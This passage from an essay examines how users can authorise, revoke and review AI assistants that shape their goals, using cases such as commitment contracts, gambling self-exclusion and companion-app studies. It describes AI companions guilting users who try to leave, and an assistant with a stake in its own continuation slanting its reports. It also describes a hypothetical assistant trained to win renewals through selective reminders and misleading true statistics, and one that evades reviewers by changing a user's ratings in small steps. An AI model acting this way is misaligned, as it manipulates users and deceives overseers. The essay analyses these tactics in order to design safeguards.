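Other people should be able to see that Alice allowed this kind of change in advance. Before she starts using the assistant, she could write down which of her goals it may try to change and how, so that it can't influence the list. A friend should keep a copy. She might let the assistant argue with her about anything and help her learn to enjoy Bach, but forbid it to make her worry less about her health. She would be agreeing to a method and a direction, so she wouldn't have to foresee how an argument or a year of concerts would change her.

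They should also be able to find the change in the original messages. A friend who doesn't understand why the assistant chose its words could still notice that Alice mentioned her cholesterol eleven times in September and never in January, with no discussion in between. If Alice had been convinced instead, the friend would find the arguments in her messages.

Finally, the person should still hold the goal after hearing the best case against it, and any relevant bad news, from people the assistant didn't choose. Only this check is likely to catch an assistant that argued openly but was selective about the reasons it gave. Convinced Alice passes if she hears the case for the diet and still rejects it. Soothed Alice fails the first two checks and may well fail this one.

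These checks should work better against crude influence than against a superior digital mind, which could predict what the friend would say and prepare Alice for it weeks earlier. Alice would be safer forbidding it to try to change the goals that matter most to her than relying on anyone to detect the change afterwards. The checks can also mistake a person's own change of mind for a produced one. People often lose interest in a diet on their own, and someone who did so while using an assistant might look just like Alice after she was soothed.

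For that reason, failing the checks should restrict the assistant, not Alice. She can order whatever she likes, and nobody should put her back on the diet. But the assistant should not take her new indifference as permission to steer her further that way until she has thought it over with somebody else. She loses a little help if the goal really is her own, but if the assistant produced it, the restriction stops the assistant from using that change of mind as authority for another.

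## Revocation and how hard leaving should be

Even with the assistant restricted in this way, Alice may want to end the whole arrangement. When it refuses to order her a burger in October, she tells it to cancel everything. If it obeys, her September instructions bind her only on evenings when she was willing to cook anyway. If it refuses, she only misses a burger. But a refusal would be much worse in the marathon case, where the assistant gave her the goal before she asked for help with it. If she had signed up for a year of getting up at five and couldn't cancel, she would be stuck with the assistant's goal even after she had seen through it.

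In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever can bind can also release, so a person who binds only himself isn't bound at all. The obvious remedy is to let somebody else control revocation, the withdrawal of an authorization before it ends.

### A promise to refuse

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of her husband "only as his corrupted later self". When he inherits, his ideals have faded. He asks her to let him revoke the document and says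 he releases her from her promise. She refuses because she thinks that only the young man could release her and that he no longer exists.

Parfit sympathized with her view. He thought what matters in survival is psychological connection, which weakens as a character changes. But if the older man is somebody else, the young man has given away another person's land, and if they are the same person, it is hard to see why he can't release his wife from her promise to him. A more modest defence is that he is one man who chose in advance how he would make this decision and gave his wife a veto. The peasants' interest in the land also strengthens the case for refusing him, and nobody has a comparable interest in Alice's dinner.

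The wife's refusal is easier to trust than an AI's would be, whatever the truth about personal identity. She has known him both with and without his ideals, and nothing suggests she gave him either outlook. She would presumably be richer if she gave in, so she isn't refusing for her own benefit. If Alice gave her assistant the wife's role, it might be defending a goal it had given her, and its makers might lose a customer if it let her leave.

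His promise also has an avoidable flaw: it asks his wife to treat any change of mind as corruption. He might have grown greedy, or he might have learned that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year. She has to refuse him in both cases or break her word. If he had asked her to refuse unless he could show that he had learned something new, she could have used her judgment.

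### Who can cancel, and when

Alice could arrange for revocation in at least four ways.

| How she can cancel | On the wet Thursday | If the plan was a mistake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, by saying so | She gets her burger | She is free immediately | It may not bind her when it matters |
| By giving a day's notice | She cooks or goes hungry | She is free on Friday | Someone may persuade her during the wait |
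| With a friend's agreement | The friend decides | The friend decides | The friend may be unavailable, mistaken or persuaded |
| At once, provided she has decision-making capacity | She gets her burger | She is free immediately | Somebody has to assess her |

The last rule suits P, who loses capacity in mania. Alice has capacity every evening, so for her the rule works like instant revocation, unless the assistant is the one assessing her. In that case the assistant could keep its authority by treating her wish to cancel a sensible plan as proof that she is confused.

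Alice can combine the notice period with help from a friend, who might have the power to release her before the day is up but not to make her wait longer. If her sister arrives unexpectedly with three hungry children, Alice can call the friend and ask to be released early. If the friend is asleep or sides with the assistant, Alice is still released on Friday.

### Why one day can be enough

Delay works because a person may want to avoid today's effort but not tomorrow's. Suppose the runner has agreed to run every day. Each run takes the usual 6 in effort and gives 10 in benefit, and each run she skips brings a penalty of 3 the next day.

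If she can cancel at once, she compares today's run, which is worth −1 to her now, with staying at home, which is worth 0, and she cancels. If cancelling takes a day, she can't get out of today's run and is deciding only about tomorrow's. That run is worth +2 to her and cancelling it is worth 0, so she keeps it. She makes the same comparison every day, so she never gives notice, even though each day she would cancel that day's run if she could.

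She can still leave for a good reason. Suppose her knee starts to hurt, and the effort of each run rises to 11. Tomorrow's run is now worth 0.5(−11 + 10) = −0.5, so she gives notice. She also skips today's run and pays 3, but from tomorrow she is free. Nobody has to judge whether her knee is an excuse, because she wouldn't give a day's notice just to avoid today's effort.

This is harder in practice than in the model, where temptation lasts exactly one day. The notice period has to outlast the temptation, so its length should depend on how long the temptation lasts, not on how much the goal matters. Two hours might be enough for Alice's burger, if the restaurant closes at nine. P's mania lasts for months, and a notice period that long would be useless to him if he changed his mind while well.

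Instant cancellation would also be less of a problem if Alice or the runner couldn't rejoin the next morning. If cancelling ended the runner's arrangement for good, she would save herself today's −1 but lose tomorrow's +2 and every run after that, so she would stay. A waiting period before rejoining could therefore keep her in the arrangement while leaving her free to quit at any time. It wouldn't work if she wrongly believed she could manage on her own, and it would be hard on someone who left because of a sore knee that got better in a week.

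### How well people choose their own restrictions

All this assumes that the runner has set her penalty high enough. Economists have tested whether people do, mostly with bank accounts in the Philippines. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an account that the Green Bank of Caraga offered to 710 randomly chosen clients. A client could lock up her savings until a certain date or until she had saved a certain amount. The account paid ordinary interest, so the restriction was its only special feature. She couldn't change the terms later, but the bank would release the money for a hospital bill, a death in the family or a move out of the area if she brought documents to prove it. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

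*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher contract with the same bank. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) tested an account at another Philippine bank. Savers committed to regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them.

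In the fourth experiment, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019, *Who Chooses Commitment?*) asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 that they would get only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The second offer never pays more than the first, so one reason for a member to choose it is to make herself go.

| Experiment | Share who accepted | Average effect | What went wrong |
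|---|---|---|---|
| Savings (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | Balances up 81 percentage points after a year | Half of those who accepted never made a second deposit |
| Smoking (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 3 to 6 points more likely to pass a test after a year | 66% of those who accepted failed to quit |
| Regular saving (John) | 27% | 585 pesos (about $14) more in the bank by the goal date | 55% of those who accepted defaulted and paid the penalty |
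| Gym visits (Carrera and colleagues) | 32% to 64% | 3.5 more visits in four weeks | Those who accepted lost an estimated $8 to $19 each |

The average effects are encouraging. The first three include people who turned the offer down, so the effect on those who accepted was probably larger. The smoking result is especially useful because it comes from a surprise test after a year. The contract had ended six months earlier and nobody had money at stake, which suggests that the benefits of a restriction can outlast it. But bank employees visited many of the smokers every week to collect deposits, and J-PAL, a research centre that studies poverty, notes that nobody knows how much of the effect was due to those visits. Two of the three researchers also had ties to a company that offers commitment contracts online.

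The contracts seem to have harmed many people, which the averages don't show. In the savings experiment, 62 clients chose to lock up their money until they reached a target amount, and John reports that only six reached it within a year. The sums were often small, but the other 56 could get their money back only by reaching the target, showing they had an emergency or finding a loophole. Ashraf and colleagues point out that a client could have borrowed the missing amount from a friend for five minutes, though they found no sign that anyone did.

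In John's experiment, 80% of savers chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Almost everyone either stopped after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. John takes this pattern as evidence against bad luck as the reason people stopped, because bad luck would have interrupted plans at all stages. She suggests that many people underestimated their lack of self-control and chose penalties that were too weak.

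The runner could make the same mistake. Suppose she thinks she gives future payoffs a weight of 0.55, when the true figure is 0.5. She expects the run to be worth −6 + 5.5 = −0.5 to her on Tuesday. A penalty of 1, due on Wednesday, would then make skipping worth −0.55, so she chooses that penalty and expects to run. On Tuesday, the run is actually worth −1 and skipping is worth −0.5, so she stays at home and incurs the penalty. She would have been better off with no penalty, or with one above 2. Making it slightly harder to leave can therefore be worse than making it no harder or much harder.

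A better forecaster could warn her that a penalty of 1 won't work, and a more capable AI might do this very well. But the AI could also work out how large a penalty would keep her in an arrangement she had come to dislike, so she shouldn't let it set the penalty alone.

Carrera and colleagues found another reason for caution when they also offered members $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. In a later version of the paper, they report that about half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less, which is hard to see as self-control. The researchers suggest that many people misjudge what such offers are worth, and they checked that members hadn't simply confused the two contracts. Whether people accepted a contract was almost unrelated to how much of a self-control problem they had or thought they had.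 When the researchers told some members how often they had been to the gym and that people tend to overestimate their future visits, fewer of those members committed to going more.

The estimated losses depend on a model of what exercise is worth to people, and Carrera and colleagues say that contracts may work better in other settings. Still, Alice's request for a strict arrangement is weak evidence that she needs one. She should start with a short notice period and lengthen it if she finds herself cancelling plans she still believes in. Before she signs, someone should also show her how well she has kept to earlier plans. Her assistant would be a good choice for this if it had no interest in her signing.

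### Shut out on request

Some gamblers accept a far stricter restriction than a day's notice. Gamstop's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?* explains that the United Kingdom's national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling will not end an exclusion early. After the chosen period, the exclusion continues for another seven years unless the person requests a code and phones to end it. The lines are open only from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m., so nobody can end an exclusion on impulse in the middle of the night.

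The Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, has a milder rule for people returning to a company after excluding themselves. The customer has to contact the company and then wait one day. Staff check that he has thought about his decision, but the Commission doesn't require them to judge whether he should gamble again. Like the runner's day of notice, the rule tests whether his wish lasts and lets him judge whether it is wise. British gamblers who have set a deposit limit also have to wait 24 hours before raising it, according to the law firm Harris Hagan.

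Many people want the strict version. Gamstop (2026) reported in July that 614,738 people were on its register, more than half of them for five years, the longest period available. Since late 2024, people who choose five years have been able to have the exclusion renew automatically. More than half of them were choosing this by the end of 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK*. Australia's national register lets people cancel early. *BetStop* (2026), from the communications regulator ACMA, reports 54,859 registrations between August 2023 and the end of 2025. By then, 19,724 of these people had finished or cancelled their exclusion, but the figures don't separate the two.

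These numbers measure demand, which the gym experiment gives reason to distrust, and they don't measure whether people gamble less. Someone on the British register might still bet in a shop, and someone on the Australian one might use an unlicensed website. The case for a hard exit here rests more on how limited the restriction is. A man who excludes himself by mistake loses only a pastime, and the register doesn't change his opinion of gambling. It would be much riskier to give five years of irrevocable power to an assistant that could change what he wanted.

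### Persuasion during the wait

A notice period protects Alice from her own impulses, but it also gives the assistant time to persuade her to stay. Suppose the runner has thought it over and now values the benefit of each run at only 5. Tomorrow's run is worth 0.5(−6 + 5) = −0.5 to her, so she gives notice. Her assistant has until tomorrow to get her to value the benefit at more than 6. It might show her a graph of her progress, or remind her that a friend said she looked well. If she then withdraws her notice, she will look like someone who has reconsidered a rash decision.

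A longer wait, such as a week's notice, protects her better against temptation, but it also gives the assistant more time to try to persuade her.

Gambling rules offer a partial remedy. The Gambling Commission requires companies to take all reasonable steps to stop sending marketing to someone who excludes himself, as soon as practicable after he does so. Under its marketing guidance, they must not resume even after his exclusion expires, until he makes a positive decision to return. This keeps companies from luring people out of a commitment, whereas Alice needs silence to keep her assistant from talking her into staying. From the moment she gives notice, it should not raise the subject of her plan. If she wants to hear the case for staying, she can reread what she wrote in September or ask her friend.

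An assistant that runs the rest of Alice's day could still influence her without mentioning the plan, for example by filling her evening with cheerful news about amateur athletes. Alice could avoid this by arranging for the assistant's influence to stop as soon as she cancels and for any external limits to end later. If she said "stop" at seven on Thursday, the assistant would send no more reminders and give up any control over what she reads. The delivery company would keep blocking her fast-food orders until seven on Friday, without the assistant's involvement.

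The two parts should be treated differently because a block, unlike persuasion, doesn't affect her judgment. She can spend the evening annoyed with it, decide the whole plan was silly, and be free the next day. If the block was a mistake, she has lost one dinner, but she may never find out that continued persuasion was a mistake.

Splitting the right weakens the arrangement in some cases. Nobody outside can enforce getting up at five to train, except perhaps a friend who holds a deposit. If Alice has asked the assistant only to encourage her, stopping the encouragement ends the arrangement immediately. That weakness seems acceptable, because encouragement she can't switch off is the kind of help most likely to trap her.

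Under Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person who has consented to the use of her personal data may withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The organisation must tell her about this right before she consents. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

The rule covers data, not commitments, and an organisation may have another legal ground for using someone's data, such as a contract. But an assistant can't steer Alice well without reading her messages. If it relies on her consent to read them, making her wait a day before it stopped would appear to break the rule. The delivery company needs little more than her identity and the time the block ends, and it may have a different legal ground for keeping that information. So the rule fits a split right fairly well.

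Making it as easy to leave as to join is a good principle even where the law doesn't require it. If one tap at eleven at night was enough to give the assistant control of Alice's dinners, one tap should be enough to take it back. A company that thinks this makes leaving too easy could make people wait a day before they join.

### When the chatbot won't say goodbye

Even a perfect right to leave helps only someone who wants to use it. Some AI companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, already try to change users' minds as they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. The researchers judged 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative, with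 rates ranging from 13.5% to 59% across those apps. Some replies made the user feel guilty, others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few ignored the goodbye.

The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and sold no premium extras at the time. Its example shows that a companion app can let people leave politely, though one app can't show that the business model was the reason.

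De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 adults. Each chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows what happened after each reply. Its last column comes from another study, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

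| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| It complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| It asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
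| It says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Participants had a prominent button for ending the conversation, so only the reply kept them there. Curiosity explained why they stayed after the promise of one more thing, and anger led people to write more after every kind of manipulative reply. Many were just being polite. Enjoyment didn't explain their staying. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving.

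These effects are small, with people staying about a minute longer with a chatbot they had just met, and the study can't show that such replies would keep anyone for months. But each reply was a single fixed sentence, not tailored to the reader. A further experiment found that the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

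The last column is more worrying. The reply that kept people longest didn't make them want to give up the app, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Needy and coercive replies put people off. A company that dropped any reply that drove customers away would therefore drop the needy and coercive ones and keep the most effective one.

A more capable AI could act before Alice tried to leave. If it predicted in early October that she would want to cancel in the middle of the month, it could make the second week unusually pleasant, and she might never want to cancel. She would still have the right to cancel, and she could truthfully say she had never wanted to use it. Her staying would then be no better evidence that the arrangement suited her than her authorization was when the assistant had shaped her goals. A rule requiring the AI to stay silent after she gives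 notice can't help if she never gives it. An arrangement that ended automatically would protect her better, because it would end even if she never wanted to leave.

### An assistant that depends on being kept

One reply in the experiment was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" This was presumably false of the chatbot that sent it, but a digital mind might one day say it truthfully. Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences that can go well or badly for it. If Alice's assistant did, and the company would delete it when she cancelled, then cancelling could harm the assistant.

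That would give the assistant a moral claim, though not necessarily a claim to go on steering her. A live-in nurse may lose her wages and her home when a patient recovers. She can fairly ask for notice and for help finding another job, but not for the patient to stay ill. Deletion may be much worse than losing a job, so the assistant's claim might be much stronger. But it can continue to exist without any say over Alice's dinners. The company could find it other work, or Alice could keep it to talk about Bach and withdraw its permission to influence her.

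This answer fails if the assistant can be content only while steering her, because its distress when she cancelled would be real and no other work would relieve it. Even so, the company that built it with this need should bear most of the responsibility. If needing to steer someone gave a mind the right to do so, companies could make it harder for customers to leave by building needier minds.

The assistant's stake is also a conflict of interest, whether or not the assistant has a moral claim. It reports on Alice's progress and predicts how she would manage alone. If its survival depends on what she concludes, it has a reason to slant both the reports and the predictions, and it may do so without intending to deceive her, as people often do when they judge their own case. Alice could allow for the bias of a tailor who tells her she needs a new coat, but she would find this harder with a more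 capable AI because she wouldn't know how much to discount what it said.

The conflict exists whether or not AI systems have welfare. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, all of which grow when users stay longer. A company can train an assistant that feels nothing to act as though losing a user would distress it.

If the assistant's survival really did depend on Alice, hiding this from her would be wrong, because she might care. But telling her as she was leaving would put her under the same pressure as the needy chatbot's reply. The company should therefore tell her before she authorizes anything, and ideally promise to keep the assistant running whether she stays or leaves. She could then leave without harming the assistant, and it would have less reason to stop her.

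## Renewal, expiry and outside checks

A right to leave also doesn't help Alice if she is too busy to use it or forgets that the arrangement is still running. In either case, an arrangement that expires unless she makes a fresh decision to renew it would end, whereas one she has to cancel would continue.

This would matter little if people promptly cancelled whatever they no longer wanted. Research on subscriptions suggests that many don't.

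### What happens when people do nothing

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used records from a large American payment card network to follow subscribers to ten services. The subscriptions renewed automatically, but when a card expired or went missing, the subscriber usually had to enter the new card's details or lose the service. Around a card replacement, the share of original subscribers who were still paying fell by about 8 percentage points a month, compared with about 2 points in other months.

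The researchers could not tell whether people stayed subscribed because they weren't thinking about the subscription or because cancelling was a nuisance, so they modelled each explanation separately. The table shows how much inertia raised the services' revenue under each explanation, and how much of that increase would disappear if subscribers had to make an active choice every six months.

| Why people stay | Average extra revenue | Range across services | Share removed by a choice every six months |
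|---|---|---|---|
| They aren't paying attention | 87% | 14% to 230% | 45% |
| Cancelling is a nuisance | 120% | 17% to 259% | 48% |

If inattention is the explanation, subscribers to the average service considered whether to continue in only 18% of months. This was not a randomized experiment, but the drop doesn't seem to come from people moving their subscriptions to another card, because their other spending on the account soon recovered almost fully. A more serious limitation is that the models take the original subscribers as given, when people who know they forget to cancel may never sign up.

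Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this with 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in 2018. Each reader got a randomly chosen trial offer, which lasted two or four weeks and was free or cost €0.99. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed.

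Automatic renewal cut the number of newspaper readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35%, and the number who subscribed at any time in the study by 23%. In the first months after the trial, readers offered automatic renewal still spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed than the others, but the difference shrank and had reversed by the end of the study. The people whom automatic renewal kept subscribed hardly used the newspaper's website.

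Miller and colleagues estimate from these choices that between 35% and 55% of readers had no inertia. The rest had an 81% to 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they wanted to end. Between 83% and 92% of these inert readers knew this about themselves, and many avoided the offer because of it. The estimates rest on a small minority, since only 0.28% of readers subscribed during the trial period. They also come from a setting where cancelling took a phone call, a letter or a message.

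Many people foresee their own inertia, but Alice shouldn't count on being one of them. People who accepted automatic renewal were up to five times as likely as readers in general to be unaware of their inertia, so an arrangement that continues by default may attract the people it suits least.

Suppose Alice no longer wants her assistant's help but has an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel. The chance that the arrangement is still running after six months is 0.85⁶, or about 38%. If it expired every month, it would end at the next expiry date. It is a conjecture that the newspaper figure applies to an AI assistant. Alice would notice the assistant refusing her a burger sooner than she would notice a card payment, but she might notice quiet encouragement later than either.

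Expiry can also end arrangements that people still want. If Alice forgets to renew, she eats a few burgers before signing again. But if P, the man with bipolar disorder, forgot a form and his directive lapsed, he could lose everything in his flat again. He may go a long time without needing the directive, so little would remind him to renew it. It would be better for his clinic to arrange a regular review and keep the directive in force if the review is late. Expiry by default suits arrangements in which a gap does little harm but unwanted steering could do a lot.

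Renewal should not be too frequent either. Einav and colleagues doubt that requiring an active choice every month would be best for subscriptions, because automatic renewal is convenient. If Alice had to renew every morning, she would soon tap "yes" without reading, and her renewals would be no better evidence than silence that she still wanted the arrangement.

### Asking the same person again

Renewal is most useful when a person's goals have changed but the AI is still following the old ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on what its user wanted at the start. If he approved of some unhealthy thought patterns then, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even though he was bound to question them later. A renewal date would give him a chance to say he now wanted something else.

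It doesn't help if the chatbot has kept him from questioning them, because he will ask to stay as he is, as Bob the conspiracy theorist would. Carroll and colleagues make this point about retraining an AI, but it seems to apply equally to renewal, because in both cases the AI gets new instructions from someone it may have influenced.

How a question is asked can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran review research suggesting that people often form their preferences when asked about them. Their answers then depend on the wording, the order of the questions, and whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. "Would you like to keep your support?" and "May an AI go on influencing your dinners for another month?" could refer to the same agreement but get different answers. Alice should therefore settle the wording in September and have someone other than the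 assistant ask.

Each renewal could also make her more likely to renew again, even if the assistant did nothing to encourage it. The same review describes evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. People also tend to persist with something they have already invested in. A long series of renewals is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

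A careful reviewer could miss a large change that happens in small steps. Suppose that in September, Alice rates how much she cares about her health at 80 out of 100, and the assistant lowers this by 2 points a month. She renews the authorization monthly, and at each renewal a reviewer compares her rating with the previous one. Because people's ratings vary with their mood, the reviewer ignores any change of 3 points or less.

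| Renewal | Her rating | Change since the last rating | Change since September |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 76 | 2 | 4 |
| Sixth | 68 | 2 | 12 |
| Twelfth | 56 | 2 | 24 |

After twelve renewals, her rating has fallen by 24 points and no reviewer has found anything wrong. A reviewer who compared each rating with the original would have noticed the decline at the second renewal, when it reached 4 points.

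But that comparison would also pick up changes the assistant didn't cause. Suppose her rating would have fallen by 1 point a month anyway, as the fright of her blood test wore off. The reviewer would notice the drop at the fourth renewal, but the ratings alone wouldn't show that the assistant hadn't caused it. If the reviewer treated every such change as manipulation and insisted on the September goal, the review itself would cause lock-in.

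The opposite mistake is to accept her explanation and measure from the new rating. The assistant could then lower her rating by another 4 points before the next warning. She might approve six of these changes in a year and end up at 56. The reviewer should keep comparing against the original rating, even after accepting that she has changed her mind.

An assistant that knew the rule could also lower her rating by exactly 3 points, or change something nobody asked her to rate, such as how much she enjoys her friends' company. If the assistant kept her rating at 80 when it would otherwise have changed, the reviewer would see no difference.

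### What different records can reveal

Alice's original goals are worth recording in words as well as numbers. She might write, "I want to be fit enough to walk in the hills with my sister when I'm seventy." A year later she could still rate her health at 80 but mean that she wants to look thin, and only the sentence would show the change. It should be dated, and the assistant should not be able to edit it. The record won't help if the assistant shaped the goal before she wrote it down, as in the marathon case. It would also show very little if she wrote something vague like "I want to be healthy", which is easy to reinterpret.

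A log of what the assistant did can help explain a change that the statement reveals, as it would for soothed Alice. Her phone or messaging service should keep the log, because an assistant that kept its own could leave things out. Even a complete log shows only what the assistant did, so it would have no entry for a dance class the assistant never mentioned.

### Time away

If Alice spends some time without the AI before renewal, she can find out what she wants when it isn't steering her, and this can reveal effects that neither record shows. The best evidence that time away from a technology changes people's judgment of it comes from social media.

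*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. These people spent more time with family and friends, spent more time watching television alone, and reported greater well-being. After the experiment they used Facebook much less and placed a lower value on it, so their answer to how much they valued it would have depended on whether they were asked before or after the four weeks.

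A later experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, *Digital Addiction* (2022), also found effects that outlasted the intervention. People who were paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments stopped. The researchers took this as evidence that social media is habit-forming. When they let people set limits on their own future screen time, use fell substantially.

These results suggest that Alice should decide whether to renew after some time away from the assistant, when habit has less influence on her decision. But neither experiment tested a personal assistant, and time away doesn't return a person to a neutral state. In the Facebook experiment, people became less politically polarized but also knew less about the news, so they could be seen as more reasonable or just less informed. Similarly, if Alice cares more about her health after two weeks alone, this suggests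 that the assistant was affecting her, but it doesn't show which view is better.

A break also reveals influence only if it wears off. Bob would refuse renewal after one step without conspiracy theories, but Carroll and colleagues also consider irreversible changes, which a break would not reveal.

Alice might also manage badly without the assistant and conclude that she needs it. She may be right, just as people who see badly without their glasses are right to put them back on. But she may also be managing badly because the assistant has made her dependent on it. She can't tell which from one break, though she might from several. If she wanted the assistant to help her learn to cook for herself, she should do better in each successive break.

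Even without a full break, Alice could wait a few days after her last reminder before giving her verdict. Forethought proposes a similar delay for systems that recommend things to read or watch. It suggests they should learn from ratings that users give a few days later, when users can judge whether the content was worthwhile. Forethought acknowledges that people may struggle to judge this accurately, and a few days might be too short for an influence to fade.

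### Someone else to check

Someone other than the assistant that did the steering should compare the statements and read the log. A human reviewer may notice that Alice no longer sounds like herself, but is likely to miss subtle methods of steering. It would help if the reviewer worked from the records and never talked to the assistant, because the assistant would have fewer chances to persuade them. The assistant could still choose its messages to Alice knowing that the reviewer would read them later.

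A second AI could read every message and look for patterns that a friend would miss, but it may share the first one's faults. Suppose each AI overlooks 30% of the cases in which the assistant has steered Alice improperly. Both will overlook 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3) if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if they have exactly the same blind spots. In that situation, the second AI catches nothing the first one missed and creates false confidence.

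This is a realistic worry, because the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested gave users little protection. A second AI from a different company, with no stake in whether Alice renews, would probably be safer, although companies may train their systems in similar ways. She could also test it by having her friend give it twenty logs, ten of them with improper steering secretly added. If it found only two of the ten, she shouldn't rely on its approval. Finding all ten would be less conclusive, because the friend could add only the kinds of steering he thought of.

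### Less power for less time

Limits on what the assistant may do, and for how long, reduce the harm from undetected influence, though they don't help anybody detect it. In the illustration, if the assistant lowered Alice's rating by 2 points a month for three months, the rating would fall by 6 points, not 24. So the methods that could affect her most should have the shortest terms. She might permit recipe suggestions for six months, but attempts to change how she feels about food for only a week at a time.

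A short term may also give the AI less reason to influence her, just as Bob's AI had no reason to convert him if it planned only two steps ahead. But if the AI expected her to renew, it would also count the later rewards, and the short term would no longer deter it. Short terms therefore limit harm more reliably than they improve the AI's motives.

### An agreement for October

Alice could combine these checks in a one-page agreement. She writes this one with a friend on 30 September, before the assistant has had any part in her dinners.

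| Subject | What Alice writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | I want to cook at home five evenings a week, because my blood test was bad and I want to stay fit enough to walk in the hills with my sister. I also want to keep seeing my friends. By spring I want to manage without help. |
| Permitted methods | The assistant may suggest recipes and send me one reminder an evening, choosing the time and the words. The delivery company will refuse my fast-food orders unless I'm ill or have guests. |
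| Forbidden methods | The assistant may not tell me anything false, mention my father's heart attack or favour a business that pays for it. It may not try to change how much I care about my health, my friends or having its help. It may not use my news, inbox or calendar to influence me. |
| Exit | If I say "stop", the assistant stops at once and doesn't mention the plan again. The delivery company lifts its block 24 hours later, or sooner if my friend asks. |
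| Expiry | Everything ends on 31 October. If I do nothing, it stays ended. The assistant may not ask me to renew. |
| Review | I manage alone until 15 November. That day I write down what I want and why, and only then reread this page. My friend compares the two, reads the log that my phone has kept, and asks me, "Do you want an AI to influence your dinners for another month?" No new agreement may last longer than a month. My friend keeps this page for every later review. |

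Suppose the assistant is honest. In October, it sends reminders on most evenings, and Alice cooks about five times a week. During the break, she cooks twice a week. On 15 November, she writes that she still wants to eat better, but five evenings is too many because she is missing her sister's dinners. Her friend sees that the goal has changed and checks the log for the reason. The log contains recipes and short reminders, and nothing about her sister or how often she should cook. The change is probably Alice's own, so she signs a new agreement for four evenings.

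She cooks three times a week in the second break and four times in the third. By then she can manage without help, as she wanted, and lets the agreement lapse. Because of the checks, she ate more takeaways for a few weeks and her friend spent several hours reading. The checks might also have led the friend to question her about an ordinary change of mind.

Now suppose the company has trained the assistant to win renewals. It predicts which evenings she will probably cook anyway and sends reminders only on those. At the end of the month, it tells her, "You cooked on nineteen of the twenty evenings when I reminded you, and on only one of the others." This is true, but it makes her believe she can't cook without reminders. During the break she expects to fail and cooks once a week. On 15 November, she writes that she needs the assistant and wants to sign up for a year.

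The agreement didn't allow the assistant to try to make her value its help more. It tried anyway, but her friend may not realize this, because the figures look like good evidence that reminders work. He might notice that her September page says she wants to manage without help and her November page doesn't. Even if he misses this, she can't sign up for a whole year at once. If she does no better in the second and third breaks, he will have a stronger reason to suspect that the help is making her dependent.

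Alice could have exposed this trick by changing the agreement slightly, so that a coin toss decided each evening whether the assistant could send a reminder. The assistant could then no longer pick the easy evenings, and comparing evenings with and without reminders would fairly test the reminders' immediate effect. The comparison would not measure a slow change in her goals, because that would affect both kinds of evening.

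A more capable AI might find a method that none of this would expose. The parts of the agreement most likely to hold are those that work even if nobody notices a problem, such as the assistant's lack of access to Alice's calendar and the end of its permission on 31 October. These limits depend on someone or something other than the assistant controlling its access. Alice's phone could enforce the expiry date by cutting the assistant off. If she relies on the assistant to stop by itself, she is trusting the system that the date was meant to restrain.

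### The European ban on manipulative AI

Alice's agreement relies on people who know her. The law could provide a check that doesn't depend on her or her friend having written a good agreement. The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies to a system that meets all of these conditions:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
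- its aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision;
- it thereby causes her to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken;
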